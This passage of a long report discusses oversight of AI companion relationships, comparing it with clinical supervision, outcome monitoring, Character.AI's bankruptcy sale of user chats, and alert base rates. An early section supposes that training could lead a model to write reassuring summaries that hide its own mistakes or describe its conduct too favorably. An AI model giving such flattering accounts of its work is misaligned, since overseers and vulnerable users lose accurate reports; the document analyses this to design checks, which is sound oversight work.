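Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a user is in distress. "I would die without you" could be a cry for help or a line spoken to a vampire character. Nguyen and colleagues had to pick out their 41 transcripts of pure role-play by hand. Excluding them was reasonable for that study, but a safety reviewer who ignored all role-play would miss people who use a character to say something true. The cautious approach is to ask the user, which is possible only if the user knows about the review.

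An operator could also ask the AI system for an account of the relationship. This would save a lot of reading, but the account would be a different sort of evidence from a counsellor's. A counsellor remembers the sessions, while the AI may have only a few saved notes to work from, and its summary would probably repeat any bias in them.

Models can also misread a relationship when they have the full text. Gemini 3 Flash missed most of GPT-4.1's boundary-setting, pushback and referrals in Chu's study, and the two AI judges in *CoMPASS* scored the same replies very differently. These results suggest that a model's summary could be wrong about exactly what a supervisor wants to know. Both studies had models read conversations that researchers supplied, so they don't show whether a model describes its own conduct too favorably.

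Training could lead a model to hide mistakes, though presumably not out of shame or fear of failing a course. If a developer rewards summaries that reviewers like, and reviewers like to hear that all is well, the model may learn to write reassuring summaries.

The operator can check for this by having people read a sample of relationships in full and count how many of the problems they find also appear in the model's summaries. It would also help to require the model to quote the exact messages behind each statement. Sharma and colleagues designed their software, which reviews therapy sessions for human supervisors, to include the lines of the transcript that caused an urgent alert, so the supervisor can disagree with the alert before she acts. Without such checks, a model's summary is useful for finding where to start reading, but it is poor evidence that a relationship is healthy.

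### Who reads the conversations

Under ASPPB's guidelines, clients must consent before a trainee shares what they say with a supervisor. The supervisor is a specific person with professional duties who uses the information to improve that client's care and train the therapist. A companion system's user may have accepted pages of terms without imagining that anyone would read the chats. The reader might be an employee or contractor of a company that profits when the user keeps talking. Full logs, including late-night messages, also give that reader far more than a supervisor normally hears.

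Users who learn about the review may hold back, as supervisees do when they fear judgement, or move to a product that has no oversight. Hiding the review would be worse, because users would have no choice about it and good reason to distrust the product once they found out. Sharma and colleagues propose telling therapy clients before the first session that AI tools are involved, not just in a footnote in a consent form. A companion system could likewise tell users about the review before the first conversation.

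Many people would probably refuse to let a stranger read their chats. Nguyen's transcripts came from an earlier survey of 303 companion users, of whom 167 agreed to donate their conversations for research. Nguyen's analysis excluded 37 of these donors because they had sent only screenshots of fragments, which left 130 people, or 43% of those surveyed. Refusing a research request is different from refusing a safety review, but an operator that reviewed only volunteers could expect to miss a large share of its users.

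Reviewing chats on the user's device exposes them to the fewest people. Nguyen and colleagues ran their analysis on models they hosted themselves, so no outside AI company received the transcripts. The language model in Sharma's design needs less than six gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have. But on-device review does little for privacy if the operator keeps a copy of every chat. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. If the result of the review stays on the device, any warning reaches only the user, who may not want to hear it.

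In aggregate analysis, software processes the chats and staff see only totals, such as how often the system responds to distress with a question. These totals could reveal a decline like the one Chu and colleagues found in GPT-4.1, or a change in tone after an update. They could easily miss severe problems that affect few people, such as the heavily involved users in Nguyen's data.

Users could instead request a review. This is the clearest form of consent, and the user can explain what was role-play and what has happened offline. It would suit someone who has begun to worry about their own use, but it wouldn't reach the pregnant patient who thinks her midwife is lovely, because she sees nothing to review. Offering a review at a regular check-in might reach a few more people than a button in a settings menu.

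Some cases will still need a person to read one user's conversations at length, and the operator then has to limit who can read them. In Sharma's design, the software strips identifying details before analysis, only the supervising clinician can open a session, and the system logs every access. The researchers tested the software on interviews from a research dataset, so they have not yet shown that these protections work in a clinic.

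Removing names protects users less in companion chats, because someone who has spent months describing her sister, her boss and her town may be recognisable without her name. Giving the reviewer only short extracts would protect the user better but could hide the gradual change the reviewer is looking for. It seems better to let a few trained people read whole chat histories, with the user's consent wherever possible, than to let many staff read extracts. The operator should also delete the reviewers' notes on a fixed schedule, because it can't guarantee who will own them later.

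### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). TechSpot reported that much of the company's engineering talent and some of its intellectual property were going to Disney, which left the user data as the main asset for creditors. Long, emotionally candid conversations are valuable because developers can use them to train chatbots that sound more human and keep people engaged. A buyer could therefore build a product that encourages dependency using the same records that could help a reviewer spot it.

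The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia tried to attach nine conditions to any sale, but the contract form for bidders left out all nine, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition then became the lead bidder. Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that the company's offer depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users again, and that Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

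In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to stop the auction of users' chats. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the buyer would get users' profiles and IP addresses along with their chats, which included conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. In its privacy policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. According to the states, the deal did not limit how the buyer could use the data or require it to honour deletion requests.

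The package also included the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. Those scores show that supervising AI relationships can itself produce sensitive records. If a reviewer writes "increasingly isolated, may be suicidal," an insurer, an employer or an advertiser might want that note, and the company's creditors may have a claim to it.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that the service will continue under its new owner and that user data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval, and *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gave the hearing dates as 7 and 8 December.

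There is a reasonable case for transferring some of the chats, because a companion that loses its history may no longer be the one the user knew, and people have grieved when such services closed. This justifies transferring only the chats of users who want to continue, and using them only to keep the service running. The new owner could ask each user, transfer the chats of those who agree and delete the rest after a few months. Creditors would probably get less money, so a bankrupt company is unlikely to do this voluntarily. An operator that wants users to accept long-term review should set these terms while it is still solvent, and regularly delete old chats and reviewers' notes.

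## Whether supervision protects clients

A user who lets strangers read months of private messages gives up a lot of privacy, and should get some protection in return. Professional bodies require clinical supervision because they assume it protects clients. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patients in cognitive-behavioral therapy* (Alfonsson, Spännargård and colleagues, 2017) describes this assumption as a causal chain in which supervision improves the therapist's work, which in turn helps the patient. The evidence for this chain is limited, especially for the effect on patients.

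### What the trials found

Schreyer and colleagues screened about 15,000 titles and abstracts, found 32 studies of supervision's effects, and could pool 13 of them. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

For patients' symptoms, *g* was −0.24. On a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points, patients whose therapists had the supervision under test would finish 2.4 points lower (less depressed) than the comparison patients. The 95% interval runs from −0.48 to 0.00, so the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a benefit of almost five points. The result just misses statistical significance, but this doesn't show that supervision does nothing for patients.

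| Outcome | All comparisons (95% interval) | Against passive controls | Against other supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapist's competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Alliance with the patient | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Patient's symptoms | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | −0.28 | −0.11 |

The overall averages are hard to interpret because they mix two kinds of trial. Some compared supervision with a passive control, such as no supervision. Others compared two similar forms of supervision, such as live comments on a screen and feedback on a video afterwards. The effects on competence and alliance were large and significant in the first kind of trial but close to zero in the second. Therapists therefore seem to learn from supervision, and the format may not matter much. But each of these figures is based on three or four comparisons, and the difference in effects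 between the two kinds of trial was not significant.

Neither of the separate figures for symptoms is statistically significant. (The published table seems to have swapped their intervals, but both include zero.) Therapists can apparently become much more competent without their patients improving to match, possibly because competence, as researchers measure it, has little to do with recovery. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no link between patients' outcomes and either the therapist's competence or adherence to the treatment manual, although a smaller meta-analysis found a modest link with competence.

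The studies are weak. Schreyer and colleagues assessed the risk of bias, which is the chance that a study's methods skewed its result. Only three of the 16 randomised trials had a low risk, and all 16 of the other studies had a serious or critical risk. Often the researchers had not published a plan in advance, which leaves them free to measure several things and report whichever came out well. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for all three outcomes.

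Kühne, Maas and colleagues (2019) reviewed 15 studies in *Empirical research in clinical supervision* and found most consistently that supervisees liked supervision and thought it helped. They warn against confusing satisfaction with effectiveness. The pregnant woman whose midwife never mentioned her weight, for example, was satisfied with her care. In one trial they describe, depression fell whether or not the therapists had supervision, but patients of the supervised therapists were more satisfied and less likely to drop out. Keeping patients in treatment is a benefit that a symptom score might not show.

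A meta-analysis by Keum and Wang, which Schreyer and colleagues summarise, correlated what happened in supervision with what happened in therapy, including clients' outcomes. It found a small but significant association that varied widely between studies. The influence could run either way, since a therapist whose clients are improving probably enjoys supervision more.

### Does it matter who supervises?

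If skilled supervision helps clients, those whose therapists have better supervisors should improve more. *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice* (Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 3,030 clients at an American university counselling centre, where 39 supervisors oversaw 80 therapists. Differences between supervisors accounted for less than 1% of the variance in clients' outcomes. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, clients whose therapist had a supervisor one standard deviation better than average would do at most a tenth of a standard deviation better.

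Whipple and colleagues repeated an earlier study and got the same result, and the two studies together cover more than 9,500 clients. The American family therapists' association (AAMFT) notes conflicting findings in its *Outcomes framework for supervision*. In 2009, Callahan and colleagues attributed about 16% of the variance to supervision.

Even a share of zero would not show that supervision is useless. The share would be zero if all 39 supervisors helped clients equally, and the study had no unsupervised therapists for comparison. The result does suggest that a scheme would gain little by searching for exceptional supervisors, at least on ordinary symptoms.

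Some supervision is bad enough to harm the supervisee. In *Inadequate and Harmful Clinical Supervision*, Hanus, Swords and colleagues (2013) used ratings from 34 experts to draw up 16 descriptions of inadequate supervision and 21 of harmful supervision. They then surveyed 363 supervisees. By these criteria, 93.0% were receiving inadequate supervision at the time and 35.3% harmful supervision. The criteria for inadequate supervision may be too strict to be informative, since almost everyone's supervision met them, but the figure for harm is harder to dismiss.

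Cook and Ellis later surveyed 310 Americans who had finished their degrees and were working under supervision towards a licence. They classed 77.7% as receiving inadequate supervision and 30% as receiving harmful supervision, though the harmful figure rose to 62.3% on a count designed to be more protective of supervisees. The supervisees often had not recognised the problem. Those with a written supervision contract were less likely to have inadequate supervision, but this may be because careful supervisors are more likely to write contracts.

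Alfonsson and colleagues had expected few unwanted effects, but acknowledged that there was little data. These surveys make that expectation hard to believe for supervisees. Because the surveys relied on supervisees' accounts, they do not show how often clients were harmed. Users of an AI system would be even less likely to recognise poor oversight, because they would normally never meet the reviewer, so someone would also have to check the reviewers' work.

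### Clinicians who knew the rules

For long relationships, boundary violations, collusion and dependency matter more than symptoms, competence and alliance. Neither Schreyer's review nor Kühne's reports a study that measured whether supervision reduced these harms, and no such study seems to exist. The case that supervision prevents them rests on clinical experience, including that of Glen Gabbard, who helped develop the slippery-slope account of misconduct.

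*Clinicians Need to Be Sensitive to Patient-Doctor Boundaries, Says Gabbard* (Psychiatric News, 2016) reports a talk that year in which Gabbard called his earlier hopes for education naïve. By then he had spent 30 years evaluating, treating and advising on clinicians who had committed serious boundary violations. He had expected clinicians who learned about small early departures, such as gifts, hugs and too much self-disclosure, to stop before they reached the serious ones, but violations continued.

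Some of the people sent to Gabbard were respected clinicians with no history of ethics problems. They knew the rules but persuaded themselves that their case was an exception. Some said that sex had been the only way to prevent the patient's suicide. Others said that they and the patient were truly in love and that the feeling had nothing to do with therapy, or that after a blameless career they had earned one small lapse. Gabbard connected this with research showing that most people judge their own moral lapses more leniently than other people's. A lecture on boundaries would not help such clinicians much, because they already agree with it and think it applies to other people.

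Gabbard may be too pessimistic about education, because he saw the clinicians for whom it had failed. A therapist who remembered a seminar and decided not to give a patient her home number would never have been sent to him. His cases show that education is not enough, but they don't rule out that it prevents some violations. Kroll found a similar gap in the argument that small boundary crossings lead to violations.

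Gabbard thought the best way to prevent boundary violations was for every therapist, however experienced, to consult a respected colleague regularly. Psychiatric Times' *Prevention of Boundary Violations* explains that consultation should be routine because even an ethical therapist can gradually rationalise her behaviour with one patient, and by then she may not think she needs advice. A consultant who has known her work for some time can notice that she is treating this patient differently. The therapist may also start to imagine, during a session, what the consultant would say.

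The same article describes how therapists can corrupt consultation by choosing a friend who will approve of whatever they do, or by leaving things out. One therapist who was regularly having sex with a patient told his consultant only about "struggles with countertransference", a therapist's own emotional reactions to a patient. According to MDedge, a medical news site, Gabbard advises psychiatrists to be open about unflattering details and to pick a consultant who will readily challenge them. The advice is good, but the therapists most likely to follow it are probably not the ones most at risk.

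Complete logs would make it much harder for an AI system to hide an episode like this from its reviewer. But a company could still choose a reviewer it could rely on to approve, or persuade itself that its product is an exception.

### Proof that supervision cannot lend

A developer therefore cannot cite supervision's record as evidence that a similar scheme would protect its users, and an AI oversight scheme needs its own trials. The benefit to clients is small and uncertain, and researchers have not measured the harms that matter most here. The clearest gains are in what therapists learn, and these are the least likely to carry over to a system that does not learn from its reviewer as a person would.

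Supervision may still prevent rare disasters that these trials could not have detected. On average, supervision in Schreyer's studies lasted about 13 weeks, but a therapist may take much longer to go from being on first-name terms with a client to having dinner with them. The studies were also too small. If 1% of therapists committed a serious violation each year, only about four of the 1,614 supervisees in all 32 studies would do so in 13 weeks. If 1% of unsupervised therapists committed a violation during a longer trial and supervision halved that rate, the trial would need roughly 4,700 therapists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

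This reply explains why the evidence is missing, but it would apply equally well to a useless practice. O'Leary (2021) reviewed the research, found little evidence that supervision contributes substantially to clients' welfare, and still encouraged clinicians to continue it "with a critical eye". That is sensible for professions that already have supervision, because dropping it would be risky. An AI company without such a scheme can introduce one for some users before others and compare the two groups, and it may have enough users to detect a rare harm.

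For example, a companion company could invite adults to join a trial when they open an account, and randomly assign volunteers to one of three groups. All three would keep the usual safety filters and response to suicidal messages, because withholding those would be unethical. The first group would get nothing more. The second would fill in a short monthly form about which people they had seen and whether they had tried to use the companion less. The third would fill in the same form, and trained reviewers would read the most worrying histories. The reviewers could offer the user a conversation or change the companion's instructions for that person. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether any benefit came from the reviewers or from people thinking about the questions.

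After a year, interviewers who did not know which group anyone was in would ask every participant the same questions. The main outcome might be serious overreliance, defined beforehand as both repeated failure to cut down and the loss of an important relationship. Other readers, also unaware of the groups, would check a random sample of histories from each group for boundary erosion and collusion. If the researchers counted only the problems that reviewers found, the third group would look worst because reviewers had been looking for problems there. Complaints would also be a poor measure. *The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada* warns against assuming that disciplinary figures track misconduct, since patients may report some kinds more readily than others.

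If review reduced serious overreliance from 2% of users to 1.5%, the researchers would need about 10,800 people in each group at the end of the trial to have the same 80% chance of detecting it. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their Character.AI users over a year, and with similar losses this trial would have to start with nearly 88,000 people. No study of therapists has been nearly that large, but the sale of Character.AI covered more than 21 million American accounts.

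Two of the trials in Schreyer's review suggest how such a study could go wrong. In one, the researchers randomised patients instead of therapists, and patients whose cases came up in supervision did no better than the others. The therapists may have applied what they learned in supervision to all their patients, which would have hidden any benefit. Similarly, if reviewers found a fault in the companion and the company corrected it for everyone, the first two groups would benefit too. The company would have to fix anything dangerous at once, but it could save smaller improvements for a separate trial that compares versions of the model.

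In the other trial, supervision that included listening to recordings had almost no effect on patients' symptoms compared with no supervision. The researchers suspected that the listening took time away from discussing the cases. Reviewers of long chat histories could easily have the same problem, so a trial of such review should record how much they read and what they did about it. *Beyond the "Acid Test"*, a review of how researchers evaluate supervision, builds its approach around fidelity, meaning whether people delivered an intervention as intended. If the reviewers had no time to act, a finding of no benefit would be weak evidence about review done properly.

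The trial should also count people who left because they felt watched, people who stopped confiding in the companion, and people who lost a relationship that had been helping them. Most of the supervision studies that Kühne and colleagues reviewed did not report on negative effects. Outside researchers should publish the plan before the first user joins and analyse the results themselves, because the company would have a financial stake in the outcome.

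## Tracking change over months

To read only the most worrying histories, reviewers need a way to find them. Therapists use routine outcome monitoring for this with their own clients. A client repeatedly answers the same short questionnaire, and software compares the answers with an expected course. Lambert (2015), in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, traces his system to a consulting job for an American health insurer that wanted to stop managing every clinician and concentrate on the clients who weren't improving. An AI operator is in a similar position, since nobody can read every chat.

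### A questionnaire before each session

In Lambert's system, the client spends about five minutes before each session answering 45 questions about distress, relationships, work or study, and well-being over the past week. The total runs from 0 to 180, and higher scores are worse. In the American samples, people outside treatment averaged about 45 and outpatients about 81.

The software then needs expected scores to compare with the client's own. *A routine outcome measure for youth mental health* explains that researchers pool many clients' scores to estimate an average starting point and rate of change, which together give a curve. They set the warning threshold to catch the clients who fall furthest behind it. Suppose a new client starts at 80, and clients who started there have usually dropped to 70 by the fourth session. If she scores 92 at that session, the therapist sees a graph with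 a warning that she is not on track.

The warning also triggers a second questionnaire, with 40 questions about her relationship with the therapist, her motivation, her support from other people and recent events in her life. The software lists the answers that look like problems and suggests what the therapist might do about them. Lambert describes a therapist whose client kept asking what he thought of wedding dresses. He thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. After a warning, her answers showed that she lacked support, and he realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé and that she had nobody else to ask. He suggested a session with the parents.

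The system uses one standard for change and another for severity. A change of 14 points is more than measurement error would explain, and a score of 64 or higher indicates troubled functioning. So a client who goes from 30 to 46 has got worse, even though 46 is still a healthy score. A client who scores 90 every week is in the troubled range but hasn't got worse.

### What therapists miss

In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) tested whether therapists notice deterioration without a questionnaire. According to Lambert's later account, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, predicted after each session whether the client would end treatment worse off than at the start. They knew that about 8% of clients usually do, which would be 44 of the 550 clients in the study, but they predicted it for only three. Forty clients deteriorated,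 and only one of the three predictions, made by a trainee, was right.

Lambert reports that the statistical method picked out 36 of the 40. According to the original paper's abstract, it identified every client who had deteriorated by the end, and 85% of them by the third session. Either result is far better than that of the therapists, who identified one. The method had an advantage, though, because the researchers defined deterioration by the questionnaire the method used, and the therapists couldn't see the scores.

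A method can also find nearly everyone who gets worse by warning about too many people. Lambert writes that between 20% and 40% of clients go off track, depending on the clinic. If 20% of Hannan's 550 clients had set off a warning, only 36 of the 110 warnings, about one in three, would have been correct. In *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*, roughly 20% of the patients who were reliably worse at the fourth session ended up reliably better, though the numbers were small. Some people feel worse before they improve, for example when therapy brings up a traumatic memory, so a warning is a reason to ask what is going on.

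Early trials of these warnings found large benefits. In six studies from Lambert's group, 20.1% of off-track clients deteriorated when their therapists got no feedback, compared with 5.5% when the therapists got the warning and the second questionnaire. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies of 21,699 patients and found a much smaller benefit. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.20), or slightly less than four points on Lambert's questionnaire. The effect for off-track patients was hardly larger, at 0.17. Feedback also slightly reduced dropout. If 25 in 100 patients would otherwise have dropped out, about 22 would with feedback.

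This is still the most comprehensive of the 11 meta-analyses that *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* compares. Their average effects range from negligible to medium, and the better results tend to come from off-track patients whose therapists also got the second questionnaire. Results may be weak partly because therapists ignore the feedback. De Jong and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch trial in which only half the therapists actively used the reports, and only their patients benefited. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* notes that many of the trials were too small, and that some judged the outcome with measures that weren't independent of the monitoring.

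The estimated effect of supervision in Schreyer's review was larger, at 0.24, but its interval reached zero. Researchers have estimated the small effect of progress feedback much more precisely, and the feedback takes the client five minutes a week.

### A curve without a treatment goal

The expected curve slopes towards recovery because clients come to therapy to get better. An AI counsellor could have an expected curve too. *PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI counsellors over six to ten simulated sessions, from assessment through treatment to a final stage where the client prepares to manage alone. A counsellor still on assessment in session eight would be behind schedule.

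Someone who talks to a companion system because he likes it has no such schedule. The operator could draw a curve from its other users, but if the typical user sees less of their friends after six months, that loss would count as normal. A better standard is the user's own aims, such as what he said at the start that he hoped would be different in three months. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's goals shift over months, while most methods for evaluating language models treat them as fixed, so the operator would have to ask again. For a user with no particular aim, the most defensible expectation is probably that the relationship should not leave him worse off than when it began.

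Three things can change, though, so a single line isn't enough. One is the user's state, such as his mood and how often he sees other people. Another is the system's behaviour, such as how often it asks a distressed user a question, which Chu and colleagues tracked for four weeks in GPT-4.1. The third is what each tends to do after the other acts. For example, a user might ask for reassurance as often as before and the system might give as much, but he might no longer do anything else after he gets it.

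To track the user's state, Mitchell and colleagues recommend questionnaires that psychologists have validated. These should measure how the user functions as well as symptoms, as *Deterioration in mental health* recommends. That study of patients' own accounts found that people can deteriorate without any change in symptoms. A model could instead estimate questionnaire scores from what the user types, so that the user doesn't have to answer the questions. But Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations that work only in particular contexts, and a user may feel hopeless without ever mentioning it.

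When a user says something matters as much as what they say. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The first may be exploring a subject, while the second may be in more danger even though the amount of text is about the same. Language models are poor at judging how much time has passed, even when they have the dates, so the monitoring software should calculate it.

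An operator could use its own logs to learn how much these measures normally vary. Logs show ordinary use but not what caused a change. Trials can show causes, but they usually last only weeks, and people behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Simulated users are cheap and put nobody at risk, but their stories become unrealistic over long periods. An operator could reasonably use simulations to debug a monitor, logs to set its limits, and a trial to find out whether the monitor helps anyone.

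### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI has published some measures of emotional reliance, and most of them cover much less than a month. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. It reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted. In one of the new tests, which covers emotional reliance, a grading model checks whether ChatGPT's output breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its pre-release safety review, using benchmark conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use.

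These tests grade what the model writes, so they are useful for checking whether a new version encourages dependence less than the version before. They can't show whether a person is becoming dependent, and a model could pass every test while one of its users gradually withdrew from everyone else.

OpenAI also estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, show signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI calls the figures rough. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* gives the rate per message as 0.03%, one-fifth of the rate per user.

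The count of people is closer to what a supervisor would want, but it covers one week at a time. It could be the same 1.2 million people every week, or a different 1.2 million who each have a bad week and recover. The first possibility would worry a supervisor far more. To tell which is happening, OpenAI would have to follow individuals from month to month, and none of these published figures is based on that kind of tracking.

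### Six invented months

This example and all its limits are invented. A man moves to a new city in January and starts talking to a companion system most evenings. Once a month he fills in a form about his mood and how many days he saw friends or family. Software works out how often the companion asked a question when he was upset, and how many of their chats ended in reassurance alone, meaning he asked whether he had done the right thing, the companion told him he had, and they discussed it no further.

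| | Distress (0–40) | Days with friends or family | Replies to distress that asked a question | Chats ending in reassurance alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 14 | 9 | 41% | 20% |
| February | 12 | 9 | 39% | 24% |
| March | 14 | 8 | 34% | 30% |
| April | 13 | 7 | 29% | 37% |
| May | 14 | 5 | 23% | 46% |
| June | 15 | 4 | 19% | 52% |
| Own baseline (January–February) | 13 | 9 | 40% | 22% |
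| Alert if change from baseline reaches | +6 | −4 | −15 points | +20 points |
| Fixed limit for any user | 20 or more | 2 or fewer | under 15% | over 60% |

In May, three of the four measures have moved far enough from the user's own baseline to raise an alert, although he never crosses a fixed limit. His mood has not moved that far, so a monitor that tracked only distress would have missed the change. Nobody reading a single chat would find anything to object to. On a typical evening that month, he complains about a colleague, the companion sympathises, and he goes to bed feeling better.

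Comparing each month with the one before would also have missed the change, because the share of chats ending in reassurance never rises by more than nine points in a month and the alert triggers at 20. Updating the baseline as the user changes repeats the mistake of the therapist who takes each small exception as the new normal, so the original baseline should stay in place unless the user's life has clearly changed.

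Fixed limits are still useful because some people may already be in trouble when monitoring begins. A housebound woman might see people on two days a month and end 65% of her chats in reassurance, from the first month to the last. Fixed limits would flag her every month, but comparison with her own baseline never would. She may be content, with a companion that makes a hard situation easier, or she may have been in trouble all along. It therefore makes sense to keep both standards, as Lambert's questionnaire does.

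The table doesn't show what happened to the man. In *Why do patients go off track?*, life events helped predict which therapy patients would fall behind, and he may have been put on evening shifts in April. Other users' figures would help explain the change in the companion. If it began asking everybody fewer questions that spring, an update is the likely cause. If it changed only with him, a reviewer should look at what it has stored about him and what he has been asking for.

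Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using the mathematics of dynamic systems, which would mean calculating how fast each measure is changing and looking for the point where a trend speeds up. Reassurance-only chats rise fastest between April and May. With only six monthly figures, however, one unusual month can produce a meaningless turning point.

More measures also mean more false alerts. The man's monitor checks four measures in each of the four months after the baseline, or 16 checks in total. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alert, and the errors are unrelated, about 15% of stable users will get at least one.

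### When most alerts are false

A 1% error rate would be very good for software that reads conversations. The best of the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested for users' dependence on an AI for comfort had an F1 score of 0.784. That score combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found). Suppose that both are 0.784. (The score alone doesn't settle this.)

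One in five messages in the test sets was a real case. Among 1,000 such messages, 200 are real, and the detector flags 157 of them. At a precision of 0.784, it flags 200 messages in total, so 43 of its flags are false. Those 43 come from 800 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 5.4%.

In the full set of conversations, only 178 of 12,726 user messages showed this kind of dependence, or 1.4%. Precision then becomes

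precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

Of 10,000 messages, 140 are real cases, and the detector flags 110 of them. It also wrongly flags 532 of the other 9,860, or 5.4%. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but now only 110 of its 642 flags, about 17%, are correct.

The true figure could be somewhat better than 17%, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included other signs of emotional involvement in half of the harmless test messages, and these are easier to confuse with dependence than everyday remarks are. But if 5.4% of harmless messages are flagged, someone who sends 40 a day would set off about two false flags daily, so an operator that acted on single flags would soon be acting on almost every user.

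Repeated flags over several weeks are much stronger evidence of dependence than a single flag. If 1.4% of users are truly dependent, and a detector that judges each user once a week flags 78.4% of dependent users and 5.4% of others each time, a user with one flag has a 17% chance of being dependent. The chance rises to 75% after flags in two weeks out of two, and to 98% after three out of three. Each flag multiplies the odds by 14.5 because a dependent user is 14.5 times as likely to get one.

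Requiring three flags in a row would miss half of the dependent users, because the detector fails to flag each of them about one week in five. A rule of three flags in any four weeks finds 79% of them, and 95% of the users it identifies are dependent.

This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated from week to week, which is unlikely. One effusive user tells her companion every Friday that she couldn't live without it, just as she tells her hairdresser, and a detector that misreads her once will probably do so again. If all the false flags fell on the same users every week, later weeks would add no information and precision would stay at 17%. Even if only half of them did, requiring flags in three weeks out of four would give a precision of about 29% instead of 95%.

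A different kind of evidence might fix this where more weeks of the same detector won't, because it is likely to go wrong for different people. The effusive woman's monthly form would show that she sees her friends as often as ever, and a log would show that she uses the companion for 20 minutes a day. Comparing her with her own baseline also helps, since someone who set off the detector every week from the start has not changed. The operator should also keep the same detector version as long as it can, or run the new version over the old chats, because an update could otherwise look like a change in every user at once.

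### Showing users the drift

Another possibility is to show the changes to the user, who already knows about the evening shifts. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tried this with the system's behaviour. Using a method similar to the one behind the Assistant Axis, they found directions inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that correspond to six traits, including empathy, sycophancy and romantic warmth. After each user message, before the model replied, software measured the model's position along each direction. A circular chart showed the current traits, and a second panel showed how a chosen trait had changed since the conversation began. A notice under each message showed which trait had changed most since the previous message.

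All 246 participants first chatted with a model for ten minutes without any display. Karny and colleagues then randomly assigned them to a second chat with no display, a chart that never changed, or the full moving chart. Participants rated the model on the six traits before and after each chat, and the team compared these ratings with the internal measurements on a scale from −1 to 1.

In the first chat, people's ratings were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7, and their ratings after the chat were slightly less accurate than their guesses beforehand. In the second chat, people with either display were 0.36 standard deviations more accurate than people without one. The main test compared ratings with the model's average over the chat, and there people with the moving display were more accurate than people with the fixed chart by 0.32. They were not more accurate when ratings were compared with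 the model's final state. Only people without a display became more confident that they could predict the model, although they had not got better at it.

A chart that never changes can mislead. One participant, who said they had used it to guide their ratings, rated the model mildly sycophantic after the chat, almost exactly as before, although the internal measurements had strongly indicated honesty on ten of the 13 turns. A companion product that described its character's personality only once, at sign-up, could leave users with a similarly outdated picture.

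The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the display showed participants the same measurements that Karny and colleagues then marked them against. Participants did have to combine many readings into one judgement, so they weren't simply copying an answer. But the study doesn't establish that the measurements were a better guide to the model's conduct than its replies. One participant ignored the display, read the replies, and gave the model the top score for empathy. This counted as a large error because the internal empathy score had been negative on every turn. Yet the replies did read as supportive, and what the model writes affects the user.

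The chats also lasted ten minutes, and nobody tested whether people with a display behaved differently afterwards. Some users of a romantic companion might use the chart to push the romance score up.

For a relationship of several months, a simpler display would probably help more, and it should include information about the user. The man in the invented example could open a page in June and see that he spent nine days with friends or family in January and four in the past month. He could check those numbers against his memory, which he can't do with a model's activations.

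## Case review and consultation

A page of figures could show the man in the new city that he sees fewer people than he did in January, but not what part the companion has played in that. Therapists and doctors talk through cases with this kind of problem with someone else. How much this helps depends on who asks the questions and whether anyone checks later.

### Supervisors, colleagues and groups

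Suppose a family doctor has a patient who comes every two weeks with a new pain. His tests are normal and the doctor dreads his visits, yet she has started booking him into the last slot of the day so he can stay longer.

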